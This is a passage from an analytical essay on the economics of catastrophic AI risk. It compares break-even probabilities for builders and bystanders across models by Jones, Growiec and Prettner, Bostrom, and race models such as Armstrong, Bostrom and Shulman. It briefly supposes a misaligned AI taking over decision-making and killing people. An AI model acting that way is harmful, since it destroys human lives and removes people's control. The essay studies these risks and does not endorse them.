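Jones asks about society as a whole. In his simpler model, a social planner decides how many years to run an advanced AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Growth of 10% is about five times the American average over the past 150 years. Jones calls his risk figures, 1% and 2% a year, "completely made up".

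To simplify the mathematics, he assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, as soon as the planner has chosen the number of years. One more year then brings 10% more consumption and a 1% chance of losing everything. The year is worth it as long as

value of a year of life ≤ growth rate ÷ yearly risk,

where the left side is a number of years of consumption. At a yearly risk of 1%, the right side is 10. The left side begins at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and another dollar means less to them.

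With γ = 1, the value of a year of life rises slowly relative to consumption. Consumption has to increase 55-fold before a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. For comparison, American income per head has grown about 18-fold since 1870. Over those 40 years the chance of survival falls to 67%, so the planner accepts a roughly one-in-three chance of ending human existence in exchange for making everyone 55 times richer if humanity survives.

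The planner chooses a total risk of one in three but would tolerate more. If offered the 55-fold increase as a single gamble, the planner would accept a risk of up to 40%, because success would raise utility from 6 to 10. The planner stops at 33% because another year of growth would no longer be worth the added danger.

The result is very sensitive to the yearly risk and to γ. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side of the condition falls to 5, which is less than 6, and the planner never switches the AI on. If the risk stays at 1% but γ is 2, the planner runs the AI for only 4.5 years, during which consumption rises by 57% and the total risk is 4%. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

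This model gives everyone the same growth rate, but a builder's consumption could grow faster than other people's. When the yearly risk is 2% and consumption grows 10% a year, the planner with γ = 1 refuses to start the AI. If a builder who begins at average consumption gets 20% growth instead, growth divided by risk is 10 again for the builder. Left to decide alone, the builder would run the AI for 20 years and accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

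### Cutoffs for a one-off risk

Jones also has a fuller model that is closer to the builder's decision. In it, society either adopts the AI permanently or never adopts it, and extinction, if it happens, is immediate. He calculates the highest risk at which the planner would still adopt the AI, using the break-even formula above with the whole population's expected welfare in place of one person's.

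If AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year and leaves death rates unchanged, the cutoff is 35% for γ = 1.01, which is very nearly the logarithmic case. It falls to 4.9% for γ = 2 and 1.9% for γ = 3. (The cutoffs would be much higher if AI also helped people to live longer.)

The figure for γ = 2 is well below the 13% in the static table, mainly because consumption in Jones's model keeps growing without AI. At 2% a year it doubles every 35 years, so people who wait for ordinary progress will get much of the benefit anyway. The effect is clearest in Jones's *singularity*, a hypothetical event in which AI makes consumption infinite at once. Infinite consumption justifies a risk of one in seven in the static calculation, but exactly half that, about 7.1%, in Jones's model with γ = 2, because the ordinary growth the planner would give up is also valuable. That 7.1% is only slightly higher than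 the risk justified by 10% growth.

If γ is 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values above 1.

### Rich people should be more careful

In Jones's model, rich people should be much less willing than poor people to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards, which goes against the numbered argument.

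This holds in his functions even when γ is 1. Someone who consumes a thousand times the average values a year of life at 12.9 years of their own consumption. At 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, they would refuse to run the AI, while the average person would run it for 40 years. In the static calculation, a person that rich would accept a 15% risk for a tenfold gain, compared with 28% for an average person. The rich builder in the table accepts a 35% risk only because their gain is a thousandfold.

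Poorer bystanders have more to gain. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average would accept a 26% risk for a tenfold gain, twice the risk the average person would accept. Break-even probabilities therefore vary widely among bystanders, and a well-off dentist might want to stop at a much lower risk than a farm worker would.

The functions fail for the very poor, though. With γ = 2, a person who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, about $5,700 a year, has a utility below zero, which taken literally means they would be better off dead. Plenty of people live on less than that and want to stay alive. Jones fitted the function to average Americans, so we shouldn't use it to decide what people in poor countries would risk.

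### Why eight billion lives cancel out

If success benefits everyone equally, a selfish builder and a bystander want to stop at the same level of risk. Jones's planner does too, because the size of the population cancels out.

The planner adds up the welfare of *N* people. If they all gain equally, total welfare without AI is *N* × U(no AI), and expected total welfare with AI is (1 − *p*) × *N* × U(success). *N* multiplies both sides, so it cancels, and the planner would choose the same cutoff for a village of a hundred as for the whole world.

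The number of years each person has left cancels out of the static calculation for the same reason. A child would lose more years than a founder of 40, but would also enjoy the benefits of success for longer. This changes if the benefits take decades to arrive, because a pensioner might then face the risk but die before benefiting.

Suppose one builder gains ten-thousandfold and everyone else tenfold, with γ = 1. For a planner who counts everybody equally, the builder's gain is negligible among those of eight billion others, so the planner's break-even probability is the same as a bystander's, 28%. The builder's is 61%, entirely because the builder gains more.

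The number of people still determines how much harm a selfish decision does. If the builder goes ahead at a 50% risk of catastrophe, each bystander's expected utility falls from 6 to about 4.2. This is a serious wrong to a hundred bystanders, and the total harm is eighty million times greater if there are eight billion. But the break-even probability, above which going ahead leaves bystanders worse off in expectation, is the same in both cases.

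The cancellation also depends on a stable population. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024), a blog post, supposes that AI doubles the rate of population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk of extinction then ranges from 8%, if the value of adding people falls steeply as their number grows, to 52%, if the planner counts each extra person in full. Neither case involves a builder's private fortune, but they show how much a planner's answer can depend on whether people who don't yet exist should count.

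### Future generations and other omissions

In the static table, each person loses their own life in an extinction and gives no weight to the people who would otherwise have been born. Jones's fuller model does count those people, but it also discounts the future. Discounting, births and deaths together make each year count 2% less than the one before.

When Jones lowers this figure to 0.55%, more of the distant future is at stake. If death rates stay the same, the cutoff for a singularity falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with γ = 3. As the figure approaches zero, so does the cutoff, because no finite gain can make up for the loss of an endless future. In his later paper on safety spending, Jones instead accounts for future generations with a separate term, but he admits that choosing its value raises difficult philosophical questions.

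The models also treat extinction as only a large number of individual deaths. Jones points out that his planner is indifferent between a certainty that 10% of people will die and a 10% chance that everyone will, since each person faces the same 10% risk. Many people think extinction would be worse than the individual deaths alone, so they should choose a lower cutoff than his planner does.

Both calculations leave out the option of waiting. The builder in the table must go ahead now or give up for ever, but a real builder could spend five years on safety research and then decide. Jones suggests that it may be best to delay until the risk has fallen as far as it can. A founder with a break-even probability of 61% would still prefer a 10% risk to a 40% one, so a willingness to accept a danger is no reason to hurry towards it. (A fear that rivals will get there first may be.)

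A break-even probability applies to one gamble and can't be carried over to the next. After a first tenfold gain, a bystander with γ = 1 would accept a 22% risk for another. With γ = 2, they would accept only a 1.3% risk, down from 13% the first time. Someone who kept using the first figure after getting rich would be taking risks that, by their own preferences, they should now refuse.

### Later models

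In Jones's model, the planner faces extinction immediately or not at all. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also allow it to come later. They imagine an AI that takes over the important decisions and runs a fully automated economy. If its goals agree with human welfare, the economy may grow by 20% to 30% a year. If they don't, people may die at once or decades later. Without a takeover, growth continues at 1.75% a year.

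In the paper's model, with growth of 30% and future welfare discounted at 3% a year, a planner with γ = 1 would tolerate a 45% risk of immediate extinction. The tolerable risk falls to 0.28% with γ = 1.5 and about 0.001% with γ = 2. (One sentence in the paper gives the figure for γ = 1.5 as 0.0028%, but the table beside it has 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner with γ = 1 would still choose the takeover provided humanity had at least 42 years left. With γ = 1.5, the minimum would be 196 years.

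Most of the difference between these figures comes from where Growiec and Prettner set zero utility, rather than from the modest increase in γ. They set it at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and they don't adjust the function to match the value people place on their lives. Their published thresholds are consistent with a starting level of consumption about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level, when γ is 1.5, utility is already close to its upper limit, so further growth can add very little. A year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million using Jones's consumption figure, while Jones's own estimate of its value is $250,000.

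If we keep Growiec and Prettner's growth rates and discounting but use Jones's value of life, the tolerable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16% for γ = 1.5, and from 0.001% to about 8% for γ = 2. (The 16% and 8% figures are also original calculations.) Growiec and Prettner therefore have a sound argument that a ceiling on utility makes people more careful, but their very small thresholds are a poor guide to how careful people would be.

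Patience can raise or lower the tolerable risk of immediate extinction in their model, depending on γ. If the planner discounts the future at 0.2% a year instead of 3%, that risk rises from 45% to 88% with γ = 1, because centuries of rapid growth count for more. With γ = 1.5 it falls from 0.28% to 0.08%, because almost all the value of those centuries comes from being alive to see them. So a founder's stated concern for humanity's long-term future could be a reason for either boldness or caution.

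Growiec and Prettner, like Jones, calculate what is best for one planner. But Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, separates private investors from society and finds that investors may build too much AI because each takes the shared risk as given. In another version of the model, they build too little AI in one industry. In both versions, the danger is to output rather than to human survival.

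### Which γ fits the evidence

The size of the gap depends heavily on γ, so we need to estimate its true value. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. These studies infer people's dislike of risk from how their spending moves with the returns on their savings, and separate it from their willingness to put off spending. Reported estimates tend to be too high because of publication bias, which occurs when researchers and journals publish some results more readily than others. After correcting for this, Elminejad and colleagues find an average γ of about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. They also find that economists who build models usually choose higher values than the estimates support.

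So the evidence doesn't clearly favor either column of the table. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which most of the individual studies they cite also support, and they call 1.5 empirically reasonable. With that value and Jones's method, the static calculation gives a bystander a break-even probability of 19% for a tenfold gain. A builder who starts at the average and gains ten-thousandfold would accept 25%, and the builder who is already rich would accept about 1 in 130. The builder who starts at the average would therefore accept moderately more risk than the bystander, while the rich builder would accept much less.

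What people pay for their own safety also suggests a lower γ. In Jones's functions, a 1% rise in an average person's consumption raises the value of their life by (γ + 1/6)%, which is about 1.2% if γ = 1 and 2.2% if γ = 2. Viscusi and Masterman estimate that a 1% rise in income raises it by only 0.5% to 0.7% in America. Their estimate for other countries is higher, and is close to the figure for γ = 1 but not the one for γ = 2. Richer people save more, so consumption rises more slowly than income, but hardly by enough to reconcile these estimates with γ = 2.

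The mismatch is greatest for the people the argument is about. With γ = 2, somebody who spends $40 million a year would pay about $12 million to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. Someone that cautious would hardly dare to get into a car. With γ = 1, they would pay around $21,500, compared with $10 for the average American. The $21,500 may still be too high, but a person that cautious could still live a normal life. This is a reason to doubt that an already rich builder would refuse any risk above 1 in 7,000. Such a builder probably has more reason for caution than before, but not thousands of times more.

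All of this evidence comes from choices with small or moderate stakes, about savings accounts, shares and slightly dangerous jobs. No one has ever been observed deciding whether to risk human extinction for a thousandfold increase in wealth. Growiec and Prettner themselves warn that using γ for existential risk is "uncharted territory". None of these estimates covers the value of power, either.

People also differ in γ. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones says that the entrepreneurs designing AI may be more tolerant of risk than the average person and so more willing to take these gambles. Growiec and Prettner think the decision will probably fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, whose public statements and careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential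 risk.

Neither measures builders' risk aversion, but it is reasonable to suspect that it is lower than other people's, since people who dislike risk seldom found companies. If a builder has a γ of 1 and a bystander a γ of 2, the builder would accept a 28% risk of catastrophe for a tenfold gain, while the bystander would accept only 13%. An already rich builder with a γ of 1 would accept 35% for another thousandfold gain. An equally rich but cautious person would refuse, but is less likely to be running the company.

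## Longer life, a gain that everyone could share

More money does little for a builder who already has a fortune, but even billionaires have only a few decades left. If advanced AI led to treatments for cancer, heart disease and ageing, a founder and a nurse might both live much longer. Extra years can raise the break-even probability far more than extra money does, and they raise it for anyone who gets the treatments, whether or not they own shares in the company.

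### Why years count for more than money

Extinction takes away years of life. Money can make up for that loss only by improving the years that remain, and each extra dollar improves them less. Longer life avoids this problem because, as Jones puts it, lower mortality is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Suppose an AI system carries a 0.5% risk of extinction each year but also lowers everyone's ordinary risk of dying from 1% a year to 0.5%. Each person is as likely to survive the year as before, so any rise in income leaves them better off.

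Jones adds longer life to his model of a one-off decision to adopt AI. He supposes that AI cuts mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. As before, he also supposes that growth rises to 10% a year. The highest risk the planner would accept then rises from 4.9% to 29.0% with γ = 2, from 1.9% to 26.5% with γ = 3, and from 35% to 57% in the nearly logarithmic case.

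Most of the jump comes from a lower discount rate. In the original model, each year counts 2% less than the one before, partly because some people die. Halving mortality reduces this to 1.5%. A steady benefit is worth 50 times its yearly value today at 2% and 66.7 times at 1.5%, so the lower mortality alone justifies a risk of up to 1 − 50/66.7, or 25%. This holds for any γ because no money is involved. Infinite wealth on top of the longer lives adds little. With γ = 2, the cutoff is 30.4% instead of 29.0%.

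When AI halves mortality, concern for the distant future makes Jones's planner accept more risk, although it normally makes the planner more careful. With lower discounting, infinite consumption and γ = 2, halving mortality raises the cutoff from 3.1% to 91%. Future generations would live longer too, and the planner now gives their extra years nearly full weight. The 91% is extreme because each year counts only 0.05% less than the one before and the population grows faster for ever. Jones therefore adds a simpler example. If the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles the length of their lives, a planner who doesn't discount would accept a risk of up to 50%.

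### Age and ownership

An individual can make the same calculation. If life is equally good with or without AI, the break-even probability is 1 minus the ratio of the years a person has left without AI to the years they would have left with it. Suppose success adds 40 years to everyone's life. Someone with 20 years left would then have 60 and would accept a risk of up to 1 − 20/60, or 67%. Someone with 60 years left would have 100 and would accept a risk of only up to 40%.

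Age made no difference when success brought only money. It matters here because an extra 40 years triples the older person's remaining life but lengthens the younger person's by only two thirds.

The table below adds 40 years of life to the earlier calculations about money. As before, consumption rises tenfold for the bystanders, ten-thousandfold for the builder who starts at the average, and a thousandfold for the builder who is already rich. These calculations are original and weight all years equally, however distant.

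| Person | Years left without AI | Break-even probability, γ = 1 | Break-even probability, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older bystander | 20 | 76% | 71% |
| Middle-aged bystander | 40 | 64% | 57% |
| Young bystander | 60 | 57% | 48% |
| Builder who starts at the average | 40 | 80% | 57% |
| Builder who is already rich | 40 | 67% | 50% |

With γ = 2, the builder who starts at the average and a bystander of the same age would accept almost exactly the same maximum risk, while the limits of the older and younger bystanders differ by 23 percentage points. With γ = 1, ownership still raises the builder's limit 16 points above that of a bystander of the same age, but this is half the gap that money alone produced. The older and younger bystanders' limits are 19 points apart.

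The limit changes most for the builder who is already rich. With γ = 2, it rises from about 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 2, because another 40 years are worth far more to this builder than another fortune.

So a builder who would accept a high risk of extinction isn't necessarily greedy. A pensioner who has never owned a share might accept an even higher risk, while the builder's teenage children would have good reason to object to both risks.

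### Bostrom's surgery

Some people expect a gain much larger than 40 years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers one of more than a thousand years. Bostrom, a philosopher, did much to draw attention to the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He still takes the danger seriously, but he objects to comparing the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette. People can stay safe by refusing to play roulette, he argues, but without superintelligence they will still die, currently at a rate of about 170,000 a day.

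He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. Surgery carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it works, the patient gains many healthy years. Whether and when to operate depends partly on the patient's attitude to risk and whether a better surgeon may soon be available.

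Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy people of that age in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If that chance never rose, they would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching therefore raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

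This arithmetic is right, but the result depends on its assumptions. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The 97% limit also depends on counting a year of life in the thirty-fifth century as much as next year. If we use Bostrom's equations but discount future years at 3% a year, the limit falls to 44%.

People may also care less about each extra year as their lives get longer. Bostrom points out that few of us would toss a coin to decide between doubling our remaining lifespan and dying at once. To allow for this, he applies a risk aversion coefficient to length of life instead of consumption, with a typical value of 0.26 from research in health economics. Together with the 3% discounting, this lowers the limit to 35%. If life after success were also twice as good as life now, the limit would go back up to 61%. (The 44%, 35% and 61% are original calculations from Bostrom's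 equations.)

### What waiting is worth

The choice between now and never also leaves out the patient's option of waiting for a better surgeon. An earlier model, posted on an online forum, gives a simple rule for how long to wait. It assumes that humanity either reaches a good future with the help of a safe superintelligence or goes extinct, and that the only aim is to maximize the chance of the good future.

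Write *p* for the probability that a launch today would cause extinction, *λ* (lambda) for the yearly rate at which safety research reduces that probability, and *r* for the yearly risk of extinction from everything else. Waiting a year makes a launch safer by about *λp*. It also brings a risk *r* that humanity never gets to launch at all, and a launch would have succeeded with probability 1 − *p*, so the cost of waiting is about *r*(1 − *p*). Waiting is better as long as

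*λp* > *r*(1 − *p*).

The two sides are equal when *p* = *r* ÷ (*r* + *λ*), so the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to that level.

If *λ* is 10% and *r* is 0.1%, the launch should wait until the risk is about 1%. But someone who cares only about living to see the good future has to count their own death from cancer or a car crash as well as humanity's extinction. If that raises *r* to 1%, they would launch when the risk is about 9%. With the risk falling at 10% a year, that is about 22 years earlier than someone who cares only about humanity's survival would launch.

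Wanting a longer life is selfish but has nothing to do with owning a company, and it should put older people in more of a hurry. Suppose a founder of about forty has a 0.3% chance of dying in the coming year and a retired teacher of eighty has a 5% chance. If both count only their own survival, the founder would launch today at any extinction risk below about 3%, a limit that would rise with age, and the teacher would launch at any risk below 33%.

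In Bostrom's second model, the decision-maker can also wait for safety research, but the model counts the years people live both before and after the launch. Before the launch, everyone has a constant 2.5% yearly risk of death, which gives the average of 40 remaining years. The figures below are original calculations from his formula.

| How much safety research cuts the risk each year | Launch when the risk is down to | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
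|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 97% | None |
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

The 97% limit applies only if waiting makes the system no safer. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the limit is 19%. At that rate, a builder facing a 50% risk should wait more than nine years, even if they would accept that risk if it could never be reduced. The longest waits are in the middle of the table, because slow research makes waiting nearly useless and fast research soon brings the risk down to the limit.

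### Move fast, then pause

In Bostrom's later models, safety research progresses at different speeds before and after the first superintelligent system is built. Before then, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once the system exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work, so he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, perhaps a year of fairly rapid progress, and then a slowdown. The best pause therefore comes after the system is built and before its full release, and it often lasts for months or a few years. In many of his scenarios, it's also best to reach that point sooner than the industry otherwise would.

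Another version of the model includes safety tests. The decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the system is, and researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk of causing a catastrophe fails the test 30% of the time. The tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but a very dangerous system will fail repeatedly. The best plan is then to launch early if the results are good and keep waiting if they are bad, instead of fixing a date in advance.

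The case for hurrying also depends on whether medicine can extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer system would then lead to no more deaths among them than waiting less than ten years would now. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away.

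Bostrom's advice suits builders rather well until the system is finished. He tells them to develop it quickly and to pause only once they have a product that may be worth trillions of dollars. The builder could lose a great deal by pausing at that stage, while a bystander might lose little. Bostrom himself says that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

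### What the critics reject

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, is appalled by Bostrom's paper. One of his complaints is that the calculations count only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number who might live in the future. Bostrom openly takes this narrower view in the paper and leaves the wider one for later. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom argue for speed while denying that he recommends it.

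He also objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being instead of asking what they want. He suspects that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd and wouldn't accept even 1%. This is only a guess, but the coin-toss example also suggests that people value extra centuries much less than the simple model implies.

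Häggström's strongest objection is about consent. A patient can agree to an operation, but nobody has asked the rest of humanity. He doesn't demand that every person agree, which would amount to a ban, but he wants the support of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes the risk. A break-even probability describes a risk that someone would accept for themselves. Even if most pensioners would accept a 50% risk, a builder would still have no right to impose it on them, let alone on their grandchildren.

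A critic on a forum attacked the 97% figure with a thought experiment in which we could give 3% of people 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97%. Nearly everyone would call this monstrous. But the simple model treats it as equal to a 97% chance that everyone dies, because each person has the same 3% chance of a long life either way. The critic argued that risking everyone's death is worse, because killing 97% of people would leave survivors who could have children and carry on what people value.

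Bostrom replied that he had never meant 97% as an acceptable level of risk. It is only the level above which launching stops raising life expectancy, and the model leaves out many other things that matter. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people in a lottery differently from letting a technology advance, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even if everyone had the same chance. He also said he wouldn't endorse focusing only on existing people as his overall view.

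His reply is fair, but the critic has shown why the calculation is a poor guide to public policy. The calculation is still a reasonable account of what a purely selfish person would accept, because such a person, like a builder who cared only about living longer, would see no difference between the two cases.

Even a little concern for future generations would make people wait longer to launch. The critic who devised the thought experiment also adjusted Bostrom's second model by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. By an original calculation, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, they would wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be 16% instead of 32%.

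Bostrom argues that concern for one's own family makes less difference, because grandparents may want a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, while the young may want to hurry for the sake of their grandparents.

### Who would get the treatments first

All these calculations assume that everyone gets the longer life. If only the builders get it and γ = 2, a builder who starts at the average and gains 40 years would still accept a 57% risk, but a bystander who gets only the tenfold rise in consumption would be back at 13%. When the same two people differed only in wealth, the risks they would accept differed by little more than one percentage point. Very unequal access to the treatments could therefore create a much larger gap between builders and bystanders than wealth does.

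Bostrom recognises that people who take part in a successful launch might gain "disproportionate profits and glory", but he sets aside the question of who would benefit most. Some of his evidence suggests that the treatments would spread unevenly. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest, so existing medicine and decent living conditions clearly do not reach everyone equally. He also notes that new treatments usually go through long clinical trials and then take more time to spread around the world.

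A short delay would matter little to most people. A thirty-year-old who had to wait five years for a treatment would probably still be alive to receive it. If the retired teacher has nine years left and success would give her another 40, she should accept a risk of up to 82%. But if the treatment takes ten years to reach her, she will probably die before it arrives, and the highest risk she should accept falls to almost nothing. A founder of the same age might have paid for a place in the first trial.

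Builders might still want to share the treatments quickly. A company can earn far more from a billion patients than from a few hundred billionaires, and governments would have good reason to pay for a drug that kept their citizens healthy and working. Competition would also help if several companies could develop similar drugs. A company with no close rival might charge whatever the richest patients could afford, or give the treatment to its friends first. Bystanders would then have little reason to accept the same odds as the builder without some assurance of getting the treatment in time.

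## When someone else would build it anyway

In the calculations so far, one builder decides whether the world gets advanced AI at all, but real founders have rivals. If Anthropic's founders closed the company tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and xAI would still be building it. The founders would still face the risk of extinction, but would have given up their chance at the rewards of success.

### The price of joining in

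A builder with rivals should weigh the gain from going ahead against the *added risk*, which is how much the builder's own decision raises the total probability of extinction, given what everyone else does. Someone who lights a fire in a dry forest where forty campfires are already burning makes a disaster only slightly more likely, and if they didn't light it, they would give up a hot supper and still be in danger.

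Write *q* for the probability of extinction without this builder, Δ (delta) for the added risk, and *w* for the builder's chance of winning the race. U(win) is the value of success to the winner and U(bystander) its value to everyone else. The builder enters the race when

(1 − *q* − Δ) × [*w* × U(win) + (1 − *w*) × U(bystander)] ≥ (1 − *q*) × U(bystander).

The right side is the value of staying out, where the builder survives with probability 1 − *q* and gets what everybody gets. The left side is the value of entering, where the builder is less likely to survive but has some chance of the prize. The condition assumes that a builder who enters and loses ends up no worse off than a bystander.

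Suppose rivals alone create a 20% risk of extinction and a new builder would have a 30% chance of beating them. As before, success multiplies a bystander's consumption by ten and the winner's by ten thousand, and both start at the average. With γ = 1, success is worth 8.30 to a bystander and 15.21 to the winner, so it is worth 10.37 on average to a builder with a 30% chance of winning. Staying out is worth 80% of 8.30, or 6.64. The builder therefore enters if the chance of survival is at least 6.64/10.37, or 64%. Since that chance is already 80% with rivals alone, the builder would accept up to 16 percentage points of added risk. With γ = 2, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.35 points.

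The table adds two variations. In one, a rich builder starts with a thousand times the average wealth, which grows tenfold if the builder loses and a thousandfold if the builder wins. In the other, shown in the last row, everyone has 40 years left to live and only the winner gets another 40. All the figures are original calculations from the condition above.

| Builder | Most added risk accepted, γ = 1 | Most added risk accepted, γ = 2 |
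|---|---|---|
| Starts at the average | 16 points | 0.35 points |
| Already rich | 7 points | 0.0003 points |
| Starts at the average, and only the winner lives longer | 36 points | 19 points |

A bystander in this example should accept no added risk at all. The rivals will deliver the tenfold gain anyway if things go well, so one more company brings the bystander only danger. (If it also brought lower prices or earlier cures, the bystander might put up with a little.)

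### Joining a race one would rather stop

The most risk the builder will add falls as *q* rises, but it never reaches zero. With γ = 1, a builder who starts at the average will give up as much as a fifth of whatever chance of survival the rivals leave. If the rivals alone create an 80% risk of extinction, that builder would still add up to four percentage points.

Yet this builder would much rather that nobody built the AI. Once the total risk passes 42%, a 30% chance of winning is worth less to them than a world without AI. With γ = 2, the threshold is 13%, which the rivals' 20% risk already exceeds. Such a builder could sincerely campaign for a ban and, if the campaign failed, found an AI company.

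Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, calls this a coordination problem. When many people decide independently and all expect dangerous systems to be widely used, even those who would refuse if the choice were theirs alone have a reason to go ahead. Suppose ten builders each add two percentage points of risk. Each can truthfully say that quitting would lower the risk only from 20% to 18%, although together they are responsible for all of it.

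Employees can reason the same way. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It imagines an OpenAI researcher who recognises the danger but thinks that OpenAI would destroy the world without them, and that Google would do it without OpenAI. By staying, the researcher at least earns a large salary. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some people at AI companies call the race inevitable and join it for that reason, and Musk has said much the same about himself.

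*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) contains the most extreme form of the argument. Two players compete to deploy AGI, and whoever deploys first takes nearly everything. If the system turns out to be misaligned, both suffer the same disaster. A player decides whether to go first by comparing the payoffs from leading and following. The expected loss from disaster appears in both, so it cancels out, and a worse disaster does not slow the race. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the cases where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

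In Tan's case, the builder adds no risk, so Δ in the entry condition is zero and the builder should enter whenever winning is better than losing, even if *q* is 99%. The algebra is sound, but the harm from disaster cancels only if a rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system. It no longer cancels if the rival would also wait, or would use a delay to make its system safer.

### Cutting corners to win

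So far Δ has been a fixed number, but competitors can choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams.

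The teams settle at a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. If one team becomes slightly less careful, its chance of winning rises by the same amount however many rivals it has. But its carelessness does harm only if it wins, and it wins less often when it has more rivals, so each extra team reduces the harm it can expect from being careless. The equilibrium level of safety is µ ÷ (*e* × *n*), or 1 if that is smaller.

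Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know their own capability and teams that know everybody's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ is 2 and *e* is 1:

| What teams know about capabilities | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge makes things worse because teams can then see when a gamble would be worth taking. A team that learns it is weak can drop its precautions to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to drop some of its own, while teams that know nothing do neither.

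Adding teams can lower the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting (a high µ). Only the weak teams then take risks, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. With µ at 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Teams can also be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own, if enmity is low and skill matters little.

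In the model, "enmity" (*e*) measures how much a team loses when somebody else succeeds, so a founder who wants the prize for themselves has some even without hating anyone. An *e* of 1 would make a rival's success as bad as extinction. With the utilities used above, *e* would be about 0.45 for γ = 1 and 0.014 for γ = 2. For five teams that know one another's capabilities, with µ at 2, the probability of disaster would be 42% in the first case and under 2% in the second. If money were all the winner got, and its value levelled off quickly, there would be little reason to cut corners.

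Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar race. Paired players chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, without knowing when the race would end. An unsafe move earned more and advanced a player one and a half steps instead of one, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%.

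The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held up. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so, and they tended to do it more when behind. This fits the idea that rivals matter more than temperament, but the researchers found the pattern after their original hypotheses had failed. Only the player who took the risks could suffer the setback, too, so nobody had to decide whether to endanger an opponent, let alone everyone else. (*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives the same game to AI language models, which play more extreme strategies than people do.)

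The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pressure outside the laboratory, where a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. Governments may feel it too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who can't accept falling behind a rival country might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

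### How much one company adds

A new company may add to the risk by making the others hurry, as well as through the accidents it might cause itself. Builders who say that their own company makes no difference usually think only of the accidents.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much each additional company raises the risk of catastrophe. Each company in the model decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Arriving early improves its chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the prospects of all of them. Gan assumes that the number of companies doesn't change how dangerous the industry is at a given speed, so more companies can raise the risk only by making one another go faster. In the model, the probability of catastrophe rises from 53% with two companies to 75% with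 three, even if the third is no more careless than the others, and to 81% with four.

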